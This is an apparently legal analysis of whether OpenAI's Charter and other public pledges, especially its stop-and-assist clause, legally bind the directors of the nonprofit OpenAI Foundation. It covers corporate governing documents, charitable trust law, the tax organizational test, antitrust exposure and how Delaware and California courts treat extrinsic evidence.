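# The legal force of mission charters, pledges and public commitments by nonprofit AI labs

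## Which documents govern a nonprofit lab's directors

A nonprofit AI lab is a charity that develops artificial intelligence or pays others to develop it. Like any corporation, it acts through a board of directors, who are legally accountable for how they run it. Their duties come partly from statutes and partly from the lab's two governing documents: the certificate of incorporation, which the founders file with a state to create the corporation, and the bylaws, which are its internal rules. Labs also publish statements of principle, safety pledges and accounts of their own structure, which the public knows far better than the governing documents. In this section, an "outside text" is any written statement by a lab or its board that is not part of either governing document. The law is unsettled on how far outside texts bind directors.

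OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is the main test case. Its best-known outside text is the OpenAI Charter of April 2018, in which it pledged to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

### OpenAI's structure

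Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. In 2019 the board added a for-profit arm to raise money from investors, whose returns it capped. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the board did this because donations could not cover the cost of computing. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier.

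In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation and kept control. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every member of OpenAI Group's board and can replace them at any time. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's equity and share rights in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).

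The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group consist largely of the same people. By October 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the Group's board, all except Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site critical of the company. Those nine owe different duties when they meet as the Foundation than when they meet as the Group. Only the Foundation is a charity, so the duties relevant to a charity's pledges are those of the Foundation's directors.

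### Two meanings of "charter"

American lawyers often call a certificate of incorporation the corporation's "charter". Journalists use the verb in the same sense; The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), for example, described OpenAI as "chartered" in Delaware. The OpenAI Charter, by contrast, is a statement of principles on a website.

This confusion also appears in legal correspondence. In their letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers wrote of the mission "as stated in the Nonprofit's Charter". Most lawyers would take that to mean the certificate, but the footnote cites the web page. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement of October 27, 2025 on OpenAI's restructuring, uses "OpenAI Charter" for the website text and "PBC Delaware charter" for the certificate of OpenAI Group. Below, "the Charter" always means the website text and "the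 certificate" means the filed document.

The distinction between OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and its Charter matters because their wording has not always matched. In the certificate of December 8, 2015, OpenAI's specific purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and to release that technology as open source "when applicable". It did not mention AGI. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from law scholars, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees, dates the amended certificate to April 23, 2020. The amended version contains the purpose that OpenAI now calls its mission: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". That phrase had been in the Charter on OpenAI's website since 2018. The letter nonetheless states that the founders adopted this mission in 2015. They may well have had it in mind, but they did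 not put it in the certificate they filed that year. The Charter's pledge to stop competing with a rival and assist it is still not in the certificate.

### The texts in order of rank

Six kinds of text may affect what directors must do. Where two conflict, the higher-ranking one prevails. For instance, Delaware's corporation statute requires bylaws to be consistent with the law and the certificate of incorporation, so a bylaw that contradicts the certificate is invalid.

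| Text, highest first | Who makes it | Who can change it, and how | OpenAI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | The legislature, by a new act | Delaware General Corporation Law |
| Certificate | The incorporator, who signs it and files it with Delaware's Secretary of State | The members vote on an amendment, and the corporation files it with the state; a new charitable purpose may also need a court's approval | Certificate of December 8, 2015, as amended April 23, 2020 |
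| Bylaws | The incorporator and the first board | The members alone, by vote or written consent | Bylaws of January 4, 2016 |
| Board resolution | The board, by majority at a meeting with a quorum or by unanimous written consent | The board, by a later resolution | Written consent of September 15, 2024 on the Safety and Security Committee |
| Internal policy | The board, or officers under its authority | Ordinarily whoever adopted it, by the same route | Conflict of interest policy |
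| Public statement | Anyone with authority to publish for the lab | Ordinarily the publisher, by editing the page | OpenAI Charter |

The voting rules in the table come from OpenAI's first bylaws, which it attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it filed with California's registry of charities. The bylaws date from 2016, when the organization was much smaller. They capped the board at seven directors, and the Foundation now has eleven, so at least that provision must have changed.

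The "members" who could amend the bylaws were the directors themselves, not an outside check on the board. A person became a member on election to the board and stopped being one on leaving it. An article of the 2015 certificate, however, says the corporation has no members. Under the ranking above, that article should have prevailed over the bylaws, but the conflict probably made little difference because the directors and members were the same people. This small group therefore controlled the certificate, the bylaws and the resolutions in OpenAI's early years. The certificate differed in the procedure for changing it, which required a formal vote, a public filing and, for one clause, the consent of outsiders.

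Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, explained in a 2025 article for ProMarket that a charity cannot change its overall purpose for assets it already holds unless a court authorizes the change in a case to which the attorney general is a party. Under a doctrine called cy pres, the court must find that the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and that the new one reasonably approximates it. OpenAI's first certificate is consistent with this rule, since it "irrevocably dedicated" the corporation's property to the purposes in its third article. It is not obvious how the 2020 rewording of OpenAI's purpose clause fits with the rule. A board defending the rewording would presumably argue that it stated the old purpose more precisely and did not replace it.

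A document's rank has little to do with whether the public can read it. OpenAI's board set out the powers of its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model, in a written consent dated September 15, 2024. That consent is a board resolution and outranks anything on the website, yet Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes it as non-public. The Charter, which anyone can read, has the lowest rank.

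A higher-ranking document can also make a lower-ranking one binding. Under the 2016 bylaws, each director and officer "shall comply with any policies of this corporation regarding conflicts of interest". A director who ignores the conflict policy therefore breaks a bylaw, whereas without that sentence the policy would be an internal rule that the board could waive at will. A lab could treat a safety pledge in the same way, but the 2016 bylaws predate the Charter by two years, so they contain no such provision for it.

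A nonprofit's annual tax return looks official, but it is not one of the documents that govern its directors. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's return for 2024 had dropped the word "safely" from its description of the mission, and the *OpenAI Report Card* counts this as removing safety from the mission. That is wrong as a matter of corporate law, because the mission is set out in the certificate of incorporation, which a tax return cannot amend. The return's new wording matches the main phrase of the certificate's purpose clause, which does not include "safely". The word appears later in the clause, as Chan Loui quotes it, where the corporation "may" support efforts "to safely develop and distribute such technology". The edit could still matter in court, though less than an amendment would, because years of returns containing the word are some evidence of how OpenAI understood its own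 purpose.

### Fiduciary duty, charitable trust and the attorney general

Directors owe the corporation fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. They must inform themselves and pay proper attention before they decide (care), and put the corporation's interests ahead of their own (loyalty). In a charity, loyalty extends to the charity's purpose. The Not for Private Gain letter relies on the leading Delaware case, *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), which concerned a charitable foundation. The court held that those in control of the foundation had "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", because its founders had created it for a limited charitable purpose rather than for business in general.

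The purpose clause therefore guides directors much more in a charity than in an ordinary company. A software company's certificate typically permits any lawful business, which gives a director almost no guidance on day-to-day decisions. The Foundation's directors have to ask of each major decision whether it helps to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. That phrase is so broad that sensible people can disagree about nearly every application of it, which is why more specific texts such as the Charter appeal to anyone trying to hold the board to a commitment.

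A charitable trust is a narrower legal obligation to use particular property only for a stated charitable purpose. It typically arises when a donor gives money on those terms. One charity can therefore hold some funds that it may spend on anything within its purposes and others with tighter restrictions. The 2016 bylaws let the board take back a grant and use the money elsewhere within the certificate's purposes, but "subject to any charitable trust imposed on such funds". In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers said that whether Musk's donations to OpenAI had created such a trust was still in litigation.

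A charity has no shareholders to enforce these obligations. Its beneficiary is the public, but members of the public generally cannot sue over how directors run a charity, so the state attorney general sues on their behalf. According to Chan Loui, OpenAI answers to Delaware's attorney general because it is incorporated there, and to California's because it does business and holds assets there. Both reviewed the 2025 restructuring. Delaware's review took more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A private person can ask California's attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name, as a "relator". Musk asked for this permission, and the office refused in April 2025.

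In the recitals to his office's 2025 memorandum, the California Attorney General claims the leading role in overseeing charitable trusts, protecting the assets of charities, and "ensuring compliance with trusts and articles of incorporation". ("Articles of incorporation" is California's name for a certificate of incorporation.) The list does not include public pledges. The attorney general could still act on a pledge, but only by connecting it to something on the list.

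### The tax test on a charity's articles

Federal tax law sharply separates the founding document from everything else. Section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code exempts charities from income tax. To qualify, an organization must pass an operational test, which concerns what it does, and an organizational test, which concerns how its founders set it up. Treasury Regulation 1.501(c)(3)-1, the Internal Revenue Service's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019), gives the details.

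Under paragraph (b), an organization passes the organizational test "only if its articles of organization" limit it to exempt purposes and do not expressly empower it to do more than an insubstantial amount of anything else. "Articles" here means the instrument that creates the organization, such as a trust deed or a "corporate charter" in the legal sense. The articles or the law must also require that the organization's assets go to an exempt purpose if it dissolves.

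If an organization's articles are too broad, a record of doing only charitable work is not enough to satisfy the regulation. Declaring good intentions is not enough either, because the organization "will not meet the organizational test as a result of statements or other evidence" that its members intend to pursue only exempt purposes. On this wording, a lab whose certificate allowed it to develop and sell software for profit could fail the test whatever its published charter promised.

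OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation limits it to charitable and educational purposes within the meaning of section 501(c)(3) and requires its assets to go to another exempt organization or to the government if it dissolves. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recognized the exemption on November 3, 2016. The Charter played no part in that decision, since OpenAI published it about seventeen months later. The IRS still looks for limits on purposes and a dedication of assets in an organization's articles. *Determination Letter 202629022* (2026) revoked a members' club's exemption in part because its articles contained neither.

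The courts have been less strict than the regulation. In the Fourth Circuit case *Taxation with Representation v. United States* (1978), a public-interest lobby sued for a refund of unemployment tax to challenge the limit on lobbying by charities. The trial judge held that the lobby's articles failed the organizational test. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that a court may in an appropriate case "look beyond the four corners of the creating instrument". It added that in ordinary cases the IRS may reasonably consider only the formal documents. The lobby still lost the case on the constitutional question.

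The United States Tax Court went further in *Colorado State Chiropractic Soc. v. Commissioner* (1989), holding that how founders organized a charity is a question of fact and that all the relevant evidence counts. The society had filed loosely worded articles in April 1979, with purposes such as informing the public of the need for chiropractic care, but its bylaws of the same month contained all the proper restrictions. The IRS looked only at the articles and refused the exemption for the years before the society amended them, an approach the court thought "myopically" narrow.

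These decisions soften the rule, though perhaps by less than their language suggests. The chiropractors succeeded because of their bylaws, a governing document adopted alongside the articles. A web page published two years after the founding is much less closely tied to the articles. Both courts also used the extra material only to identify the organization's purpose, not as a source of obligations. The organizational test determines only whether a charity pays tax, while state law governs its directors' duties. The regulation itself defers to state law on how to read the articles.

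### Source of a duty, or evidence of one

Chan Loui uses OpenAI's stop-and-assist pledge to interpret the purpose in the certificate. OpenAI says it would back another developer in some circumstances, so Chan Loui reasons that its purpose cannot be to win the race itself. The Not for Private Gain statement of November 2025 addresses whether the pledge has legal force in its own right. It concludes that the pledge would have to be in OpenAI Group's certificate to bind that company, and the certificate does not include it.

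A court might treat an outside text such as OpenAI's Charter as creating a duty for the directors, or only as evidence of what their existing duty requires. The difference would matter a great deal if a rival came close to AGI and the Foundation's directors decided, honestly and after careful study, that humanity would fare better if OpenAI kept competing. If the Charter's pledge to stop competing binds them directly, they would have broken it, and their good reasons might be no defense. If the pledge is only evidence of what the mission requires, they could reply that their duty is to the mission and that they have followed it, and a court would weigh the Charter along with the other evidence.

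## What the stop-and-assist clause commits OpenAI to

A court would first have to decide what the stop-and-assist clause requires, whether it treated the clause as a source of duty or only as evidence. The three-sentence clause appears under "Long-term safety" in the Charter. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race in which nobody had time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI "before we do", it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" and suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

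### Who is promising, and how firmly

The Charter does not define "we". In 2018, before the board added a for-profit arm, the word most naturally meant the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation does not compete with other labs, but it can replace the directors of OpenAI Group, which does compete with them. If "we" still means the nonprofit alone, the clause is best read as a pledge to use that power to make the Group stop competing.

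"Commit" is one of the strongest verbs in the Charter. Elsewhere, OpenAI says it "will attempt" to build AGI itself, will "strive" to lead in certain areas and "expects" to publish less of its research. The contrast suggests that the drafters chose "commit" deliberately and meant a promise, though it doesn't settle whether that promise is legally enforceable.

Other parts of the Charter support both giving way to a rival and competing with it. OpenAI wrote near the top that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve safe and beneficial AGI, so giving way need not mean failure. Under "Technical leadership", however, it wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough. These passages are consistent if OpenAI is supposed to compete until a rival meets the clause's conditions and then stop, so a great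 deal depends on those conditions.

### The conditions

The rival must be a "project", which could be a company, a university consortium or a government program. It must also be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", two terms that appear nowhere else in the Charter. "Value-aligned" presumably refers to the Charter's own values, such as spreading the benefits of AGI widely and avoiding undue concentrations of power. A board that wanted to keep competing might argue that a company with profit-seeking shareholders cannot be value-aligned, although OpenAI Group has such shareholders too.

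"Safety-conscious" could describe any project that takes the dangers seriously, or only one whose precautions are adequate. Anthropic, which former senior OpenAI staff founded, is the obvious candidate for the label. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he added that the company had many times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

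People inside the labs have been more critical. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon was leaving Anthropic because he thought neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thought the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

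In ordinary English, "safety-conscious" describes an attitude. Reading it to require adequate precautions seems too demanding, since Pachocki's view implies that no project, including OpenAI, may qualify for long. The clause would also be of little use if it applied only once a rival had solved the problem that made the race dangerous. On the more natural reading, Anthropic probably qualifies, although a board could find credible evidence that it doesn't.

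The rival must also be close to building AGI. The Charter's definition of AGI leaves room for argument about what counts as "highly autonomous" and how much "most economically valuable work" covers. Its example of a better-than-even chance within two years makes "close" more precise by giving a probability and a period. By that standard, a project could count as close even with a 49% chance of failing to build AGI in that time. The clause could therefore apply quite early, while OpenAI still had a valuable position to give up.

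But the example is not a rule, since OpenAI called it "typical" and wrote only that it "might be" the trigger. In the same sentence, OpenAI said it would settle specifics in agreements, and the trigger may be one of those specifics. If so, there is no fixed trigger until OpenAI and the rival negotiate one. Lawyers for the board would like this reading, but it leaves very little of the commitment, since OpenAI could avoid it by never starting the negotiation.

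### A worked example

The phrase "before we do" is grammatically ambiguous, because "do" can stand for "come close to building AGI" or for "build AGI". "Success" in the example could also mean either building AGI at all or building it first.

Suppose that a rival lab is value-aligned and safety-conscious, and that even odds of building AGI within two years is the right threshold for "close". In one case, forecasters whom both labs trust give the rival a 55% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI a 70% chance. In the other, the figures are reversed.

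| Reading of "before we do" | Rival 55%, OpenAI 70% | Rival 70%, OpenAI 55% |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is close and OpenAI has not yet built AGI | Triggered | Triggered |
| The rival became close before OpenAI became close | Depends on who passed 50% first | Depends on who passed 50% first |
| The rival is close and ahead of OpenAI | Not triggered | Triggered |
| The rival will probably build AGI within two years and beat OpenAI to it | Not triggered (about 36%) | Triggered, barely (about 51%) |

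The second reading requires a record of past forecasts. If OpenAI passed 50% in March and the rival passed it in June, the rival did not come close first, even if it was well ahead by September.

The calculation for the last row assumes that the labs' chances are independent and that, if both succeed, each is equally likely to be first. Both build AGI within two years in 38.5% of cases (0.55 × 0.70), only the rival does in 16.5%, only OpenAI does in 31.5%, and neither does in 13.5%. The rival therefore wins in 16.5% plus half of 38.5%, or about 36% of cases. If the two labs' chances are reversed, the rival wins in 31.5% plus half of 38.5%, or about 51%. Real labs use similar methods and hardware, so their chances are not independent, and a difference of one percentage point would not be decisive in practice.

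The first reading best matches OpenAI's stated reason for the clause. Two labs at 55% and 70% are in the kind of late race that OpenAI feared, whichever is ahead. OpenAI's later *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the clause in similar terms, as helping others with safety "instead of racing with them" late in AGI development, and doesn't mention which lab is ahead. But if the rival has published the same pledge, this reading has the strange consequence that each lab would have to stop and assist the other.

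*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield 2021), the most detailed legal study of the clause, calls the project that receives help "the Leader". This matches the third reading, which is probably how most people would understand the sentence. This reading avoids the problem of two labs giving way to each other, but it lets OpenAI keep racing as long as it is slightly ahead, even if both labs are very close to AGI.

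### How close the labs were in 2026

By the labs' own accounts, the two-year period in the example is no longer remote. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as predicting that AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. In June 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "powerful AI" was likely if the trends behind recent progress continued for "only a year or two longer". His term "powerful AI", which he also describes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", sounds at least as demanding as the Charter's definition of AGI. A board that believed Amodei would find it hard to deny that Anthropic was close to building AGI.

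It is less clear who was ahead. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it said outperformed every rival's model. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath* that the Financial Times presented the launch as an attempt to retake the technical lead from Anthropic. If that is right, OpenAI was behind for some time before September. On the third reading, the clause may have applied over the summer and stopped applying when Astra came out. A company would find it very difficult to follow a pledge that could start or stop applying with each new model, and a sensible court would probably look for a more lasting lead.

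At the Astra press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "Welcome to the AGI era." If OpenAI has already built AGI, as he may have meant, no rival can build it first and the clause can no longer apply. But a remark at a product launch is weak evidence that OpenAI has built AGI, and neither its board nor anyone else with authority over the clause seems to have made that finding.

### Who decides, and whether a court could

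The clause does not specify who decides whether a rival meets the conditions. By default the decision would fall to OpenAI's leadership, and ultimately to the Foundation's board. All but two of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, the company that would have to stop competing. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, one of those two, Paul Christiano, joined only in September 2026.

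OpenAI has given the stop-and-assist clause neither a measurable test nor a panel to decide when it applies. It was much more specific in its agreement with Microsoft, under which Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced how the test for AGI changed. A 2023 agreement reportedly used an odd but measurable definition, the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. From October 2025, an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. New terms in April 2026 made the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", from which Willison concluded that the AGI provision was dead.

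Courts generally want a promise to be definite enough to show whether it was broken and what remedy to give. The acts this clause requires are a problem under that test, perhaps a bigger one than its conditions. "Stop competing" could mean leaving the race to build AGI, or also withdrawing ChatGPT from sale. OpenAI promised to stop competing only with the qualifying project, but if that project were Anthropic's, a model built to compete with Google would compete with Anthropic too. "Start assisting" has no minimum, so lending a few safety researchers and handing over the weights of OpenAI's best model would both count. The clause also has no end date, and OpenAI did not explain what would happen if the rival fell behind or became careless.

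A court would therefore struggle to order OpenAI to carry out the clause, but it could more easily recognize an obvious failure to do so. If board minutes recorded that a rival met every condition and OpenAI then changed nothing, its conduct would not fit any plausible reading of "stop competing." Whether the directors would also have breached their duty depends on more than the clause's wording.

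### Whether OpenAI still stands by it

On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which omits the stop-and-assist clause. The five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. In the nearest passage, Altman expects that OpenAI will at times have to work with "other AGI efforts", governments and international bodies to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is much weaker than the Charter, because OpenAI expects to collaborate but does not commit to it, and it plans to resume its own work afterwards.

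The change is more than the omission of a sentence. Altman wrote that decentralized power was much better than control of superintelligence by a handful of companies. Under the clause, OpenAI would put its effort behind a single rival, which is hard to reconcile with that preference unless the rival shares its technology widely. OpenAI's later statement *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes shared safety standards but also defends competition on the grounds that it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

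OpenAI did not withdraw the Charter when it published "Our principles". Euronews (2026) compared the old and new principles and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may well describe the company's intentions, but the Charter page still carried the clause in full on June 24, 2026, two months after the new principles appeared. Willison found the page unchanged since at least March 2019. Altman did not announce that the new principles replaced the old ones, although he promised in the same post that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". If he meant to repeal the clause, he did not explain the change as promised.

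OpenAI was left with two public accounts of its principles. On June 3, 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda that "five core principles", the ones from April, guided its work. OpenAI still described its Charter page as setting out "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". A critic would argue that a company does not cancel a commitment by publishing a different list and leaving the commitment on its website. On the text, that is a better argument than the one a lawyer for the board would make, that the later document shows current policy. The 2025 memorandum may also support the critic, since Not For Private Gain's *November update* lists the clause among the commitments that survived the restructuring.

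OpenAI does not appear to have explained how it would carry out the clause. *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the clause as one way OpenAI's structure encourages a good outcome, but describes no procedure. The closest thing to a precedent came in November 2023, after the board fired Altman. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* that the directors approached Amodei about combining the two companies, as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. Amodei quickly turned down the job. A merger would have been one way to stop competing and start assisting, but nothing in the account suggests that the directors were acting on the Charter.

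### The antitrust problem

Even a board that wanted to honor the clause might hesitate, because agreements between rivals not to compete are often illegal. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the European counterpart, and companies that break it can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Hua and Belfield analyze the clause under European law, which they expect to apply to most agreements between large AI companies, including American ones, because those companies sell in Europe.

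Hua and Belfield first consider whether making the promise could break competition law, even before anyone acts on it. Article 101(1) covers agreements between companies, so a promise that OpenAI made on its own falls outside it. But European regulators interpret "agreement" broadly. In a 2016 investigation of container shipping, the European Commission took the preliminary view that public announcements of future price increases broke the rule, even though the companies had not agreed on them directly. If several labs answered OpenAI by publishing similar clauses, a regulator might see a common understanding not to compete. The labs could then be liable even if none of them stopped competing. Hua and Belfield therefore advise OpenAI not to persuade rivals to adopt the clause.

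Carrying out the clause is riskier, because helping a rival usually involves an agreement with it. The companies might run a joint research project, form a joint venture or merge, and a merger could need regulators' approval. European competition law exempts some joint research. Under the rules in force when Hua and Belfield wrote, partners improving an existing technology qualified only if they together held no more than 25% of the market. A leading AI developer and its new partner might well exceed that. The cap did not apply to completely new products, but the partners could not eliminate effective competition in innovation.

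Outside that exemption, joint research is most likely to be unlawful when each partner could have built the product alone, when they start cooperating shortly before launch, and when their remaining rivals are weak. The stop-and-assist clause is meant for much the same situation. Hua and Belfield recommend cooperating as early as possible, but the clause does not apply until a rival is close to building AGI.

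The companies could still defend their agreement under Article 101(3), which permits restrictions whose benefits outweigh the harm. They would have to prove that the agreement made AI better or safer, that nothing less restrictive would have worked, that consumers received a fair share of the gain, and that enough competition remained. Safety gains from a slower race would be hard to prove, because competition law normally assumes that racing benefits consumers. Hua and Belfield describe a "catch-22" in which leaving more competition in place makes the agreement more likely to be lawful but less effective at slowing the race. The companies could not get clearance in advance, because the European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004 (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

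Hua and Belfield's preferred solution is for OpenAI to act alone. It could slow its own research or move staff to safety work, without discussing the timing or method with the rival. This would fulfill much of the promise to "stop competing", but it fits poorly with the rest of the clause, in which OpenAI promised to assist the other project and to settle the specifics in agreements with it.

The American antitrust risk led to a lawsuit in 2026. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes *Buist v. Anthropic*, a class action that four consumers filed on September 18 against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their products, and they seek triple damages and an injunction. Their evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations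 between labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs present this sequence as an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

These are allegations, and they concern a slowdown across the industry, not one lab's decision to help another. But they follow the reasoning Hua and Belfield warned about, that rivals' public statements can amount to an agreement. If a court accepted that reasoning, a formal contract to stop competing would be much easier to challenge, because nobody would have to infer that an agreement existed.

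Commentators disagree about whether the law should accommodate cooperation between labs. An article in Lawfare argues that genuine collaboration on safety could significantly reduce catastrophic risks, but that labs fear investigation by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks instead. The *Buist* plaintiffs do not object to the companies instead asking Congress, the White House or an agency to regulate AI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

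Most of this debate is about conversations and common standards, but the clause could require one of the strongest competitors to stop competing. A waiver as narrow as the one Amodei requested might not cover that. Directors cannot have a duty to break the law, so antitrust law gives OpenAI's board a good reason to refuse some forms of assistance. It is a much weaker reason to do nothing, because OpenAI could still decide on its own to slow down and could ask the government for permission to do the rest.

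## Outside texts as evidence of the charitable purpose

A judge might use OpenAI's Charter, including the stop-and-assist clause, to interpret the purpose in OpenAI's certificate, even if no court would order OpenAI to carry out that clause. Lawyers call outside material used this way extrinsic evidence. This is probably the easiest way for an outside text to have legal effect, because nobody has to show that the board formally adopted the text or that anyone relied on it.

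### When a court will look outside the certificate

Delaware courts read a certificate of incorporation much as they read a contract. They apply the plain meaning of the words if there is one, and consider extrinsic evidence only if the words are ambiguous. Not for Private Gain takes this rule from the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Salama v. Simon* (2024). The Delaware Supreme Court later affirmed the decision, according to the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2026).

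Words are ambiguous if they have more than one reasonable reading, even when one reading is clearly better. In *Harrah's Entertainment v. JCC Holding* (2002), a dispute over how many directors a shareholder could nominate, the judge found one interpretation of the company's documents the "most" reasonable but still examined extrinsic evidence because that interpretation wasn't the only reasonable one. He resolved his remaining doubts by applying a presumption in favor of shareholders' voting rights, which only clear and convincing evidence could have overcome. So a party can persuade a court to consider outside texts and still lose because of a presumption.

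Delaware judges sometimes ignore extrinsic evidence even when a certificate is ambiguous. Investors usually buy shares on terms somebody else wrote. An opinion in *Sergey Aleynikov v. Goldman Sachs Group Inc* describes a rule for such cases, in which the court reads an ambiguous governing document against whoever drafted it and ignores extrinsic evidence. One of its examples is the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Shiftan v. Morgan Joseph Holdings, Inc* (2012), in which investors had offered as evidence the material the company used to sell them preferred stock in 2001.

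The same court took a different approach in *Cedarview v. Spanish Broadcasting System* (2018). As McCreery explains in the National Law Review, it let the parties present extrinsic evidence about ambiguous preferred stock terms and expressly declined to apply two rules of construction that arguably conflict. An earlier case, described in Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Charter Interpretation Rules*, suggests that judges are more reluctant to use such evidence when the company's shares trade publicly. This is presumably because people who buy shares on an exchange cannot know what the drafters said to each other.

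None of these disputes involved a charity's purpose. If a court extended the rule against drafters to OpenAI, it would resolve any ambiguity in the public's favor without consulting the Charter. But the rule protects people to whom a document makes promises, and it is debatable whether a purpose clause promises anyone anything. *Cedarview* seems the closer model because OpenAI's certificate had a small group of identifiable drafters, and the Charter has been public since 2018, so a court's use of it would not surprise anybody.

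California courts are more willing than Delaware courts to consider outside texts. Not for Private Gain cites a 1968 decision of the California Supreme Court, under which extrinsic evidence is admissible if it helps to prove a meaning that the words could reasonably have. A lawyer in California could therefore use the Charter to show that an apparently plain phrase has a second meaning, whereas a Delaware judge who found the phrase plain would not consider the Charter. Which state's law would apply to OpenAI is disputed. OpenAI's lawyers acknowledged the disagreement in their May 15, 2025 letter to California's attorney general but chose not to argue the point.

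### Two hospitals that tried to change course

The California case that most resembles a dispute over OpenAI's mission involved Queen of Angels Hospital, a nonprofit corporation founded in 1927. In 1971 it agreed to lease its Los Angeles hospital to a business for 25 years, with options to extend. The minimum rent was $800,000 a year, rising to $1 million after two years. The corporation planned to spend much of the rent on free clinics for the poor. California's attorney general objected that the corporation could not give up its main purpose, however good the new one was.

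In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), Kaus, writing for the appeals court, agreed with the attorney general. He began with the articles of incorporation. The corporation's name included the word "hospital", its first listed purpose was to run one, and a clause on how to spend the hospital's income implied that it would stay open. The articles did not mention clinics, and Kaus read their catch-all clause, which allowed anything useful to the corporation's purposes, in light of the specific clauses before it. He concluded that the articles "alone" compelled the inference that the corporation had to keep operating a hospital.

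Kaus then considered evidence outside the articles. The corporation had run a hospital continuously for 44 years, and its existing clinic was inside the hospital building. It had told the state's tax board that it was in the "business of running a hospital", told federal and county tax authorities much the same, and asked the public for donations for the hospital. "Such acts further bind Queen to its primary purpose of operating a hospital," he wrote. The corporation could keep the hospital and its assets, or close the hospital and lose the assets to the successors named in its articles.

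Anyone trying to hold a lab to its public statements would want to quote the strong phrase "further bind," but Kaus didn't need the evidence to decide the case because he had already reached his conclusion from the articles. The corporation's statements also matched its articles, so he did not have to consider what happens when a charity publicly promises something that its articles leave out, which is the problem with the stop-and-assist clause.

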